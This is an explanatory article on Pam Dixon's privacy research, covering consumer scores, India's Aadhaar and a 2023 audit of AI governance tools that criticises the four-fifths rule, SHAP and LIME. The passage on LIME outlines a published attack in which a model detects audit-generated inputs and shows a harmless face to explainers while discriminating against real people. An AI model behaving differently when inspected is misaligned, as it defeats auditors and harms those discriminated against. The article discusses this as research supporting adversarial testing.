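# Pam Dixon on auditing AI governance tools and privacy-centred AI policy

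## Pam Dixon's career and her studies of consumer scores and India's biometric ID

Pam Dixon is a privacy researcher who founded and directs the World Privacy Forum (WPF), a US non-profit that studies how companies and governments use personal data. She set it up in November 2003, according to WPF's *About Us and Contact Information* page, after a research fellowship at the Privacy Foundation at the University of Denver's law school. WPF publishes research reports and consumer guides, and its staff testify before Congress and sit on international working groups. Foundations, court settlements in privacy cases, companies and individual donors fund the work, according to WPF's *About Us* page. In a May 2006 report, Dixon described medical identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone else's identity to get or bill for medical care. WPF credits her with coining the term and traces a 2008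 California law to her recommendations.

Her later work moved from health records to larger data systems. Dixon and Gellman (2014), in *The Scoring of America*, examined the scores businesses assign to consumers, and Dixon (2017), in *A Failure to “Do No Harm”*, examined India's national biometric ID. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, then audited AI governance tools, WPF's term for any guide, questionnaire, framework, code or software that people use to map, measure or manage the risks of AI systems. Robert Gellman is a privacy consultant and her long-time co-author, and Kate Kaye, a former technology journalist, is WPF's deputy director. Two bodies that publish or collect such tools recur in Dixon's work, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OECD is an intergovernmental body that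 adopted AI principles in 2019, and Dixon belonged to the expert group that drafted them, according to the OECD's *Pam Dixon* page. NIST publishes measurement standards and a risk framework for AI. According to her most recent biography, on the Federalist Society website beside a June 2025 event, Dixon co-chairs a UN group on data governance in official statistics, advises the World Health Organization's Health Data Collaborative and chairs civil society's part in the OECD's AI working party.

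### Consumer scores

A consumer score is a number, computed from personal data, that businesses or governments use to rank a person or predict something about them. WPF began work on the subject in 2007 and published *The Scoring of America* on 2 April 2014. Two weeks earlier, in an opinion piece for a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) event on alternative scoring, Dixon (2014) called such scores a modern shorthand for sorting people and predicting what they will do. Dixon and Gellman focused on scores other than the familiar credit score. By their account, these scores drew on thousands of pieces of information about a person's past, and the laws that govern lending mostly did not cover them. They included health risk scores, identity and fraud scores, and summarised credit statistics.

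Eight years later the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, covered much of the same ground. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2022) clearly explains how companies build a score from three kinds of sources. The first is public records, which list property holdings, court cases, bankruptcies and voter registrations. The second is social media posts, directories and newspapers. The third is private data from loyalty cards, warranty forms, purchase histories, search terms and the websites a person visits.

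There are several ways to turn this into a number. In the simplest systems, an expert writes fixed rules, which anyone with the documentation can follow. A predictive model uses records of past consumers to estimate how strongly each characteristic was associated with an outcome, such as a missed payment, and applies those estimates to a new person's data. The result is a probability, which the seller can put on a scale or use to sort people into groups. Machine-learning systems keep adjusting the model as data arrive, but are less transparent. With any of the statistical methods, a person's number depends on how people with similar records behaved, so the model will sometimes be wrong about an individual even when it does well on average.

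GAO found eight main uses of consumer scores: marketing, debt collection, fraud prevention, health care administration, college admissions and retention, insurance, checks for financial crime, and criminal justice. Nobody keeps a register of these scores. GAO staff reviewed the websites of 49, which they chose for variety, so the list shows the range of uses but not how common each one is.

One company sells a medication adherence score, which estimates how likely a patient is to take prescribed drugs. Another sells marketers a score based on life stage, financial behaviour and "cultural integration". The company offers in its brochure to analyse how integrated Hispanic and Latino consumers are, so that businesses can choose which products to show them. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a third score, which hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Black patients received lower risk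 scores than White patients with the same needs because the model predicted the cost of care, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. Of the harms one could allege from these three scores, this is the best documented, because the researchers could compare the score with patients' actual illnesses, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial score.

Companies that make scores dispute how much harm the scores can do. One consumer reporting agency told GAO that a faulty marketing score leads to nothing worse than a less relevant advertisement, and two makers of fraud scores pointed out that they rate transactions and leave the decision to their clients. Scores can also bring people discounts or stop a thief from using their card. But the same two fraud-score companies do not test how their models perform for different demographic groups, because they hold no data on race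 or similar traits. Their confidence about how the models perform across groups therefore rests on having left those traits out, which is weaker evidence than a test of the results.

### What the law covers

Dixon and Gellman compared the new scores with the credit score, which lenders used for decades before legislation gave consumers access to it. They urged the same scrutiny for the new scores, asking whether the factors and methods are fair, whether outsiders can examine them, and whether people can see their own scores.

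For credit, the main US statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in the 1970s. It gives people a right to see the information that a consumer reporting agency holds on them and to dispute errors, and it obliges the agency and its suppliers to correct what is wrong. A business that turns someone down because of a report has to tell them so. A score brings these rights with it only if it meets three conditions, which GAO sets out:

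- it relates to credit or to the consumer's personal characteristics;
- a consumer reporting agency provides it;
- someone uses it, or expects to use it, to decide whether the consumer is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes.

The third condition excludes many scores. A federal court in California held in 2020 that inviting someone to apply for a credit card is different from deciding whether they qualify for one, so a score used to select who gets the invitation can fall outside the Act. People who never get the offer have no way of knowing about it and nothing to dispute. Scores sold solely for preventing fraud, checking identity or processing insurance claims may also fall outside the Act. Even a score that meets all three conditions may stay hidden, because the Act exempts "risk scores" and other predictors from the file that an agency must disclose, and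 has separate disclosure rules only for certain credit scores.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination only in credit transactions. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2008 it sued the card company CompuCredit, which had cut customers' credit limits based on a behavioural score. Using the card to pay for marriage counselling or tyre repairs could count against a customer. The FTC alleged that CompuCredit had failed to disclose the scoring, and the company settled. The FTC can punish a deceptive company in this way, but consumers still have no right under this power to see a score or correct the data behind it.

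US regulators have mostly studied the problem since 2014. That May, the FTC reported on nine data brokers and asked Congress to require more openness when, for instance, an anti-fraud product stops someone from completing a purchase. Dixon testified to Congress on consumer scoring in 2019. The same year, a consumer group petitioned the FTC to investigate several scores, including one that rated job applicants partly on their Facebook likes. By May 2022 the FTC had taken no enforcement action in response. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, which would have brought more scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

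GAO advised Congress in 2022 to consider giving people rights to view and correct the data behind their scores and to learn how businesses use them. GAO still lists that recommendation as open. The two relevant bills it was following in February 2026 are much narrower than its recommendation and would make digital labour platforms disclose certain information about their scoring systems. Dixon and Gellman's account of the legal gap has held up well, and an official auditor reached much the same view. It is harder to say how much damage the unregulated scores do, partly because the companies that could measure it have little reason to.

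### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar is the largest biometric ID system in the world, with more than a billion people enrolled. Dixon was in India when it started in 2010 and did field research there until 2014. Her 2017 article mainly compares law and policy in India, the European Union and the United States, and its figures come from the Indian government and press reports.

When people enrol, the Unique Identification Authority of India records demographic details such as gender, along with biometrics including iris scans, stores them in a central database and issues a 12-digit number. To prove their identity later, people give the number and either enter a PIN on a mobile phone or put a finger on a reader, and the system checks the PIN or fingerprint against the central record. Banks, employers and police can also access the database in real time or close to it. Dixon puts much weight on this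 design. If a clinic keeps its own patients' fingerprints, a leak or misuse stays within the clinic, but a single number used at the bank, the hospital and the workplace lets whoever controls the database connect the records of a person's life.

The government presented Aadhaar as a voluntary way for poor people to collect subsidies more easily. As its uses spread, complaints about Aadhaar reached the Supreme Court, and in 2015 an interim order barred forced enrolment and restricted the card to the cooking-gas subsidy and certain other benefits. In March 2016 the government passed the Aadhaar Act, which made some uses mandatory. It avoided a full debate by passing the law as a money bill, a procedure meant for budget measures. By then 97% of adults had a number. A year later people needed one to file taxes, apply for school scholarships and book rail tickets, and children needed one to get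 midday meals at school. People with HIV needed one to get antiretroviral drugs, as did women seeking help to leave prostitution, who could use that help partly because it was anonymous. In Maharashtra the state required hospital staff to clock in through Aadhaar, and 22 doctors at one hospital stayed away from work in protest. Dixon calls this coerced consent, because people agree only to avoid losing a benefit or a job.

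Aadhaar had no privacy statute throughout this period. The government introduced a bill two months after enrolment began, but a parliamentary committee rejected it. In 2012, a group of experts under Justice A.P. Shah proposed nine privacy principles close to the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles for handling personal data that the US first stated in 1973 and the OECD restated in 1980. A 2014 bill would have put the nine principles into law and created a data protection authority, but it still had not reached Parliament when Dixon wrote. India did have rules from 2011 that classed biometrics as sensitive and required companies to get permission before passing them on. The rules barely defined consent, beyond allowing people to give it electronically. The Aadhaar Act itself had sections on information security, but it also gave the government broad access to the data, including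 for law enforcement, and its definition of biometrics was broad enough to include DNA later. Government offices also leaked data. In early 2017, journalists found spreadsheets of Aadhaar numbers through ordinary web searches, and a programming error put the bank details of a million pensioners on a public website.

The parliamentary committee had heard that biometric matching might fail for up to 15% of people, because so many Indians do manual labour, which wears down fingerprints. Dixon cites government figures that were far worse, with failure-to-match rates of 49% in the state of Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan. She takes the Jharkhand figure to mean that 49% of holders there could not be matched to their own record, but officials may have counted attempts rather than people. In that case, a person who failed twice and succeeded on the third try would add two failures to the total and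 still get their rice. Either way, a family that can never be matched loses food or fuel to which it is entitled.

The government argued that the system would deliver services, cut fraud and make administration more efficient. Supporters credit it with bringing poor people into the banking system and reducing the "leakage" of benefits to people who should not get them. Dixon accepts that wider inclusion is a gain, and describes women who used to carry inches-thick family health records in paper booklets and could now reach a health service with a fingerprint. She objects that praise for this inclusion leaves out the people the system turned away, though she does not try to weigh the gains against the losses. *Ethical challenges of digital health technologies*, a later article, reported mixed success in health programmes because patients feared for their privacy, but said that linking Aadhaar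 to health databases could make public health monitoring more efficient.

### What "do no harm" asks of an ID system

Dixon takes her central principle, "do no harm", from medicine. For identity systems, it means that neither the government that issues an ID nor anyone else with access to the system may use it against the people who hold the ID. She counts discrimination, harassment and wrongful denial of services as harms, and considers attaching ethnicity or religion to a unique biometric a harm in itself. Her extreme case is Rwanda, where killers in 1994 used paper identity cards that showed the holder's ethnicity to find Tutsis. She noted that the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, among others, had signed a set of principles for identity systems that covered privacy and discrimination but did not include a duty to do no harm.

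To apply the principle, Dixon mainly wants the law in place before the technology ("policy before technology", in her phrase), because a system that a billion people depend on is very hard to restrict afterwards. She contrasts India with Estonia, which was already subject to European data protection law when it built its digital ID. She also wants protections built into the design, so that they survive a bad government. Her model is a 1997 Ontario law on fingerprint checks for welfare recipients. It required officials to encrypt each scan and destroy the original, and barred them from using the encrypted version as a general identifier or linking it to other databases. Dixon writes that Toronto cut fraud and protected privacy this way, though she gives no figures for the fraud.

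After Dixon wrote her article, India's Supreme Court held in August 2017 that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. In September 2018 it ruled on Aadhaar in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, and four of the five judges upheld the Aadhaar Act. They let the government keep requiring the number for welfare benefits and tax returns, but struck down the provision that had allowed private companies to demand it, and banks and phone companies could no longer require it. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act, in part because Parliament had passed it as a money bill. The World Privacy Forum counts two citations of Dixon's article in the decision but doesn't identify the opinion in which they appear. Because the majority and the dissent reached opposite conclusions about the Act, the citations show that at least one judge used her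 research, but not that it led to the limits the court imposed.

Parliament finally passed a general privacy statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023, and the government issued rules in November 2025 to bring it into force in stages. The Act allows the central government to exempt its own agencies, so much of Dixon's concern about official access to the state-run ID database remains.

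Consumer scores are a scattered private trade and Aadhaar is a single state programme, but people came to depend on both before asking for proof that they worked, if they asked at all. An industry representative told GAO that colleges often didn't know what data or methods lay behind the scores they bought to recruit students and sometimes to set financial aid. India made rations depend on a fingerprint match while its own figures showed the match failing on a large scale. Dixon observed that NIST and others had tested the accuracy of biometric devices for years, but that hardly anyone had evaluated the policies under which governments used them. By 2023, she and Kaye saw the same weakness in the tools that were supposed to check AI systems. Some of these tools produce scores, and the two warned that such scores look much easier to interpret than they are.

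## How the 2023 report audited AI governance tools

Kaye and Dixon began collecting AI governance tools at the end of April 2023, according to Kaye in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), and finished their research on 31 October. They read what governments and international bodies had published, compared it with scholarly work from 2017 to 2023 on measuring fairness and explaining AI, and interviewed researchers. They did not run the tools on AI systems, so their findings concern what the tools contain. Kaye later studied governance tools in use, the subject of *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*, an episode of the podcast Privacy on the Ground.

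### The sample and the result

To count as an AI governance tool, an item had to help people map, measure or manage AI risks and put principles of trustworthy AI into practice. The definition excluded statutes, regulations and common law. Kaye and Dixon sorted tools by their contents: practical guidance, self-assessment questions, a procedural framework, a technical framework, code or software, and a score or classification. They added a seventh type, the catalogue, for collections of other tools.

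Many tools combine several types. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is mandatory for federal institutions, is a questionnaire that turns answers into an impact level. When the immigration department assessed a system for sorting visitor applications, it answered "yes" to a question about replacing human decisions that require judgement. That answer added four points, and the system received a rating of level 2 (moderate impact).

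The survey covered more than 30 items, some of which are only preliminary work towards a tool, such as a Kenyan foundation's work on datasets for African languages. Eighteen items fully met the definition. Kaye and Dixon left out corporate tools and mostly kept to national governments and international bodies, though the 18 include a questionnaire from a Ghanaian university and a policy of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

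Kaye and Dixon then searched the 18 tools for three measures that scholars had criticised: the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline from 1978, and SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining the output of an AI model. They call the use of these measures in AI governance tools "off-label", a medical term for prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators have not approved. Seven of the 18 tools (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three measures, or named a software package that relies on the four-fifths rule.

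| Tool | Measures found | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for public AI projects | LIME | Named as a possible way to explain a system |
| Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), *fAIr LAC in a box* | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | Handbook recommends them for neural networks, with a detailed workbook section |
| India's *Responsible AI* principles, from the government body NITI Aayog | SHAP, LIME | Brief mention |
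| Monetary Authority of Singapore, Veritas Initiative | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Fairness guidance cites the rule and names the packages; an earlier document suggests SHAP or LIME |
| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | Software includes a SHAP plugin; a 2022 pilot document lists both |
| US Government Accountability Office, AI accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | Cited as an example of guidance |
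| OECD catalogue of tools and metrics | All three | 15 entries |

### The four-fifths rule

Disparate impact occurs when a rule or process that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than another. To look for it in hiring, an investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, a result below 0.80 counts as evidence of disparate impact.

If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.70 and the rule flags the process. But the rule does not account for how many people applied, so it can raise a false alarm at a small firm and miss a real disparity at a large one. A small firm with ten applicants of each sex that hires five men and three women has a ratio of 0.60, but picking eight applicants at random would produce a gap at least that wide about 65% of the time. A large employer with 10,000 applicants of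 each sex that hires 5,000 men and 4,100 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, even though its gap is nine percentage points and chance would typically produce a gap of less than one point in groups of that size.

Under the guidelines, federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence, but smaller differences may still count and larger ones may not. In June 2023 Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start. It worried her that some employers and vendors treated passing it as enough.

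The result also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. It selects half of each race and half of each sex, so the ratio is 1.0 for both, even though it selects no Black women or white men. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering.

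Outside hiring, it may be unclear which outcome to count. If a fraud check clears 98% of one group's payments and 95% of another's, the ratio of clearance rates is 0.97, but the second group's payments are blocked two and a half times as often. The 1978 guidelines do not support 80% as a limit for fraud checks, loans or medical care. In a US employment case, a ratio alone cannot settle the next question of whether the selection method is job-related and necessary for the business.

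### How the rule got into software

The four-fifths rule appears by name in only one of the 18 tools. The others include it through software packages, and Kaye and Dixon had to read the packages' documentation to find it.

Much of the code is based on a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, who adopted what they called a generalisation of the 80% rule and proposed a way to repair data that fail it. IBM's AI Fairness 360, which the company donated to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, offers a "Disparate Impact Remover" that cites the paper. The remover changes input features to make groups look more alike, while keeping the order of people within each group. BlackBoxAuditing uses the same paper's repair process. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, measures disparities without repairing the data and draws on 2018 research that suggested the 80% benchmark.

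Under the original rule, an investigator who finds a low ratio goes on to ask why. Repair software that adjusts the data until the ratio improves can remove this warning without anyone learning whether the data were biased, the job criterion was irrelevant or the groups really differed in some relevant way. Lee and Floridi, in a study of mortgage lending that Kaye and Dixon cite, also noted that the repair method's performance was unstable.

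The US government is now withdrawing the rule. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), this makes it hard for the agency to act on hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the law, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines pressed employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders objected that the Supreme Court had for years enforced the ban on disparate impact alongside the ban on intentional discrimination.

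Other agencies followed. The federal personnel office deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported. The EEOC sent its proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review had not seen one when it described the plan.

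Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore told employers that their liability would outlast the guidelines, and experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advised them to keep checking for disparities. Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) defended the law as one of the few existing checks on AI in hiring. This is consistent with her 2023 warning, because a test's legality depends on whether it measures what the job requires, and the 80% ratio is only a first check. If the EEOC drops the ratio, it will remain in the code of developers who copied it, but they will have even less reason to treat it as a legal standard.

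### SHAP

SHAP divides a model's output among its input features. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1951 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those features. The second bracket is the difference that feature *i* makes when it joins the set. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. In other words, SHAP adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes.

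Suppose a model with two features outputs 10 with neither, 16 with A alone, 14 with B alone and 30 with both. A adds 6 if it comes first and 16 if it comes after B, so its SHAP share is the average, 11. B adds 4 or 14, so its share is 9. The shares and the starting value sum to the output of 30, a property that makes SHAP attractive. But the features add 20 together and only 6 and 4 separately, and SHAP splits the extra 10 equally between them. It would be wrong to read 11 as the effect of changing A, because adding A changes the output by 6 without B and by 16 with it.

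Suppose the dataset also holds an exact copy of A, as when a bank records both monthly and yearly income, and the model needs only one. Whichever copy comes second adds nothing. A's share falls from 11 to 4.67, the copy gets another 4.67, and B rises to 10.67. The model's outputs haven't changed, but B now has a larger share than both copies of A combined. I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the person who builds the explanation has to decide which features count as players, and that the answer depends on that choice.

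It is also unclear what it means for a model to lack a feature. Most models cannot run with a blank, so SHAP software usually fills it in using values from other records. When features are related, this can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for them counts towards the explanation.

Kaye and Dixon also cite a study that asked people from 30 organisations how they explained models, in which Shapley values were the most common way to rank features. In another survey they cite, many data scientists who worked with SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. This is a problem for a governance tool, whose users will often know less than data scientists.

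### LIME, and a test that fooled both methods

LIME, introduced in 2016, explains one output of a model at a time. It starts from a single case, such as a refused loan, and generates many random variations of it. It runs the model on each variation, then fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results, counting variations closer to the original more heavily. It presents the simpler model's weights as the explanation.

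Because LIME's variations are random, a second run can give different weights. An applicant could hear on Monday that income mattered most and on Tuesday that debt did. Drawing more samples narrows the differences. Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable but only hides the instability. The explanation also depends on how wide an area around the case LIME samples, because a straight line that fits a curved model well over a short stretch may fit badly over a longer one.

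In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could hide a model's discrimination from LIME and SHAP by exploiting the artificial inputs both methods rely on. They combined two models with a detector that predicted whether an input was real or artificial. The detector sent real records to a model that decided purely on race or, in one case, sex, and artificial inputs to a harmless model that used an unrelated feature. They tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The explanations often ranked the unrelated feature as the most important, although the combined model was discriminating against real people. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

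Kaye and Dixon write that this attack showed the methods "did not fulfill their stated purpose". That goes too far for ordinary use, because the attack needs a developer who sets out to deceive, and it does not show that explanations of honestly built models are wrong. The attack matters more for official checks. Companies run AI Verify on their own premises and on their own models, so the people with a motive to hide discrimination may also control the system that SHAP is supposed to explain, and a SHAP result that shows no discrimination is weak evidence in that setting.

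There is still a reasonable case for all three measures. SHAP and LIME work with almost any kind of model, and a developer can use them to spot a feature that should not matter and then test that suspicion directly. Researchers who criticise SHAP also credit it with giving insight into models and data. For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues recommend a model simple enough to understand without these tools, where one is available. The four-fifths ratio is easy to compute and can serve as a first screen if someone also tests whether chance could explain the gap. Kaye herself told VentureBeat that the rule was relevant but that people were applying it in contexts unrelated to employment.

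### How far the count can be trusted

The 38.8% figure counts passing mentions the same as recommendations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is included only because its framework cited AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance on ethical principles. AI Fairness 360 contains several methods for reducing bias, and Kaye and Dixon connect just one, the Disparate Impact Remover, to the four-fifths rule. The count falls to six of 18, or 33%, without the GAO, and to five, or 28%, if India's brief mention of SHAP and LIME is also excluded. The three clearest cases, 17% of the sample, are AI Verify, which runs SHAP; the IDB's workbook, which teaches it; and the OECD catalogue, which directs users to the software.

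The Monetary Authority of Singapore warned in an earlier document that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques "may themselves introduce bias", which is the kind of caution Kaye and Dixon want to see. But its 2022 guidance refers to the four-fifths rule as a measure of disparate impact, so the authority still belongs in the count.

Other choices lowered the figure. Kaye and Dixon found SHAP in a British government collection of AI assurance techniques but did not include that collection among the 18. With it, the count would have been eight of 19, or 42%. They also looked for only three measures, so tools with other faults could have gone uncounted. They chose the sample partly for its geographical spread, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for all governance tools. Even if it had been random, finding seven of 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 61%.

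The report says that six tools from national governments mention SHAP or LIME, but two of the six listed in its footnote come from the IDB and the OECD, which are international bodies. The correct number is four, with one each from Chile and India and two from Singapore. Andrews repeated the figure of six in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. Press coverage also stated the findings more strongly than the report did. Andrews wrote of "critical flaws" in more than a third of the tools, and VentureBeat described the Government Accountability Office as "touting" AI Fairness 360.

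The report gives both 12 and 15 as the number of flawed entries in the OECD catalogue. The figures are consistent because the 12 are the nine entries that involve Shapley values and the three that involve LIME, while the 15 also include three packages that use the four-fifths rule. The list is still too broad. It has separate entries for SHAP as a metric and as a tool, and likewise for LIME. It also includes Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a model. They share Shapley's mathematics but do not explain individual decisions, so criticism of SHAP as an explanation does not automatically apply to them. Kaye and Dixon do not say how many entries the catalogue held, so readers cannot tell what share of it the 15 represent.

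These corrections weaken the percentage more than the underlying finding, which is that official bodies were passing on methods with published faults, often without saying what the faults were. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and did not endorse those it listed. According to the catalogue's description, however, the OECD's secretariat vetted submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". A government official choosing a tool from the list could reasonably have concluded that someone had checked whether it worked.

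## The quality controls Dixon and Kaye propose

Kaye and Dixon want developers to test and document their tools, and want the bodies that run tool catalogues to check for that evidence before listing a tool. Most of their methods come from fields such as medicine, engineering and nuclear safety, where quality control is routine. They offer these methods as a starting point because nobody had yet applied such standards systematically to AI governance tools.

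### Measurement modelling

Measurement modelling is a structured way to check whether a metric measures what a policy is meant to achieve. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so a tool has to count something else instead, such as approvals. The evaluator writes down the policy's goal and what the metric counts, then looks for cases where the metric doesn't reflect the goal. The hospital score described earlier would have failed this check, because it predicted the cost of care when hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs.

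A metric also has to give stable results. Kaye and Dixon cite an audit of two systems that predict job applicants' personalities. The audit found "substantial instability" in both and concluded that neither was a valid test.

Measurement modelling can expose a mismatch, but it can't determine what fairness should mean. A lender might want equal approval rates, or equal treatment of people who are equally likely to repay, and someone has to choose between these goals before the metric can be compared with one. Chile's guidance on buying AI systems gives the first say to the public body buying the system rather than the vendor, though the two should eventually agree on the metrics.

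### The Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle

Plan-Do-Check-Act is a repeating cycle of quality management. It opens ISO 9001:2015, the current version of one of the most widely used international standards. Kaye and Dixon adapt it for governance tools as follows:

1. Plan: the developer states what the tool is for and where people will use it, assesses the risks and chooses varied test data. The developer also sets a cut-off in advance, below which the tool is not good enough.
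2. Do: the developer runs the tests, using a method that outsiders can read and judge. Some tests are adversarial, which means that testers deliberately try to make the tool fail or mislead, as Slack and colleagues did with SHAP and LIME.
3. Check: the developer examines the tests themselves, asking whether the datasets and settings were varied enough, and brings in outside experts to review them.
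4. Act: the developer improves the tool, publishes the results in a form that non-experts can follow, collects feedback and starts again.

Some versions of the cycle replace "check" with "study". The Deming Institute, which promotes that version, takes "check" to mean judging whether a change succeeded or failed. "Study" may suit governance tools better for now, since developers are still learning what a good result looks like.

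### An illustration: a hiring tool at a bank

In an invented example, a developer has built a tool for US employers that adjusts data on job applicants until the selection rates of two groups pass the four-fifths rule. A bank wants to use it for loan approvals.

The bank starts by planning. It wants people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The tool measures only approval rates, so it doesn't directly measure that goal. To find out how much this matters, the bank sets two limits. Among applicants who would repay, the two groups' refusal rates may differ by no more than two percentage points, and no more than 10% of the loans to either group may go unpaid. The bank's lawyers also check whether adjusting records by race or sex is lawful in lending.

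The bank then tries the tool on the records of 1,000 past applicants from each group. The tool leaves group A's results unchanged.

| | Group A | Group B without the tool | Group B with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 480 | 520 |
| Approved and would not repay | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 52% | 62% |
| Refusal rate among those who would repay | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
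| Share of approved loans that go unpaid | 5.3% | 7.7% | 16.1% |

The ratio of approval rates rises from 0.68 to 0.82, so the bank now passes the four-fifths rule. The tool also helps 40 more people in group B get a loan they would repay. But it fails both of the bank's limits, because the difference in refusal rates is still 3.3 points and the tool approves 60 more people who would not repay and would end up with debts and damaged credit records.

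Adversarial testers then look for ways the bank could satisfy the rule and still discriminate. They quickly find that it could approve people in group B only for very small loans, or charge them higher interest, and the tool would still count each loan as an approval.

When the bank checks its method, it finds that its figures for refused applicants are only estimates, because it knows how people repaid only if it lent to them. An outside reviewer asks how the bank made those estimates and requests a second test on another lender's records. If the result holds, the bank rejects the tool. The developer publishes the test and labels the tool as unsuitable for credit, so the next bank doesn't have to repeat the work.

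### What tools and catalogues should disclose

The label in this example is part of the documentation that Kaye and Dixon want for every tool. Developers would name the contexts in which people should and should not use the tool, and publish their test results. They would explain how difficult and expensive the tool is to run, and keep a history of changes. A data policy would cover the data behind the tool, any data it collects from users, and whether anyone trains AI on that data. Users would also have a way to complain.

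Developers would also disclose who funded the tool, any conflicts of interest and, for software, who can change the source code. VentureBeat noted that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the tools and techniques, while also developing many of the AI systems measured with them.

For catalogues, Kaye and Dixon adapted a chart from the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI*, published in June 2021. Their version has ten parts.

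| Part of the listing | Already in the OECD's chart | New |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Name, link, description, organisation, country, date | Context of use, link to documentation |
| Technical specifications | Type of tool, platform, stage of the AI lifecycle | Nothing |
| Target audience | Users, policy area, geographical scope | Affected communities among the possible users |
| Usability and accessibility | Resources needed | Ease of use, accessibility standards |
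| Trustworthiness | Relevance to AI principles | Ethics, privacy and security measures |
| Performance | Maturity | Validity and reliability, case studies, user reviews |
| Maintenance | How the developer updates the tool | Availability of support |
| Cost and licensing | Fees and licence terms | Cost of testing |
| Data policy | Nothing | Users' rights, training on data, copyright |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | Funders, commercial interests, affiliations |

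The entry on validity and reliability matters most. The OECD's chart recorded how mature a tool was, but even a tool that dozens of projects have adopted can measure the wrong thing. Kaye and Dixon's version leaves out a useful field from the 2021 chart, which covered enforcement mechanisms such as an ethics board, an ombudsman or government regulation.

### Why they would not wait for regulation

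Kaye and Dixon urge NIST to build an environment for testing governance tools and to recommend how people should develop, evaluate and use them. They ask the OECD to bring together stakeholders from different countries and turn its framework into a definitive set of best practices for anyone who publishes tools or catalogues.

Dixon and Kaye start with standards because most governance tools are not covered by a specific AI law, but people already use them, including on systems that make employment decisions. Credit scoring models had existed for about 20 years before the US regulated them, and countries spent decades finding out which privacy rules worked. Dixon and Kaye expected AI rules to come much faster, and feared that lawmakers would write unsuitable methods into them if nobody tested the methods first. They also think some tools will need binding rules, depending on how they are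 used, and that codes of conduct approved by regulators could help.

A weakness of the plan is that ISO 9001 certifies how an organisation manages its work and defines quality as meeting requirements. A developer who requires only that a tool produce a ratio of 80% could follow the cycle perfectly and still release the tool that failed at the bank. Measurement modelling and the validity entry partly address this by bringing the policy's goal back into the assessment, but only if the assessors choose the right goal.

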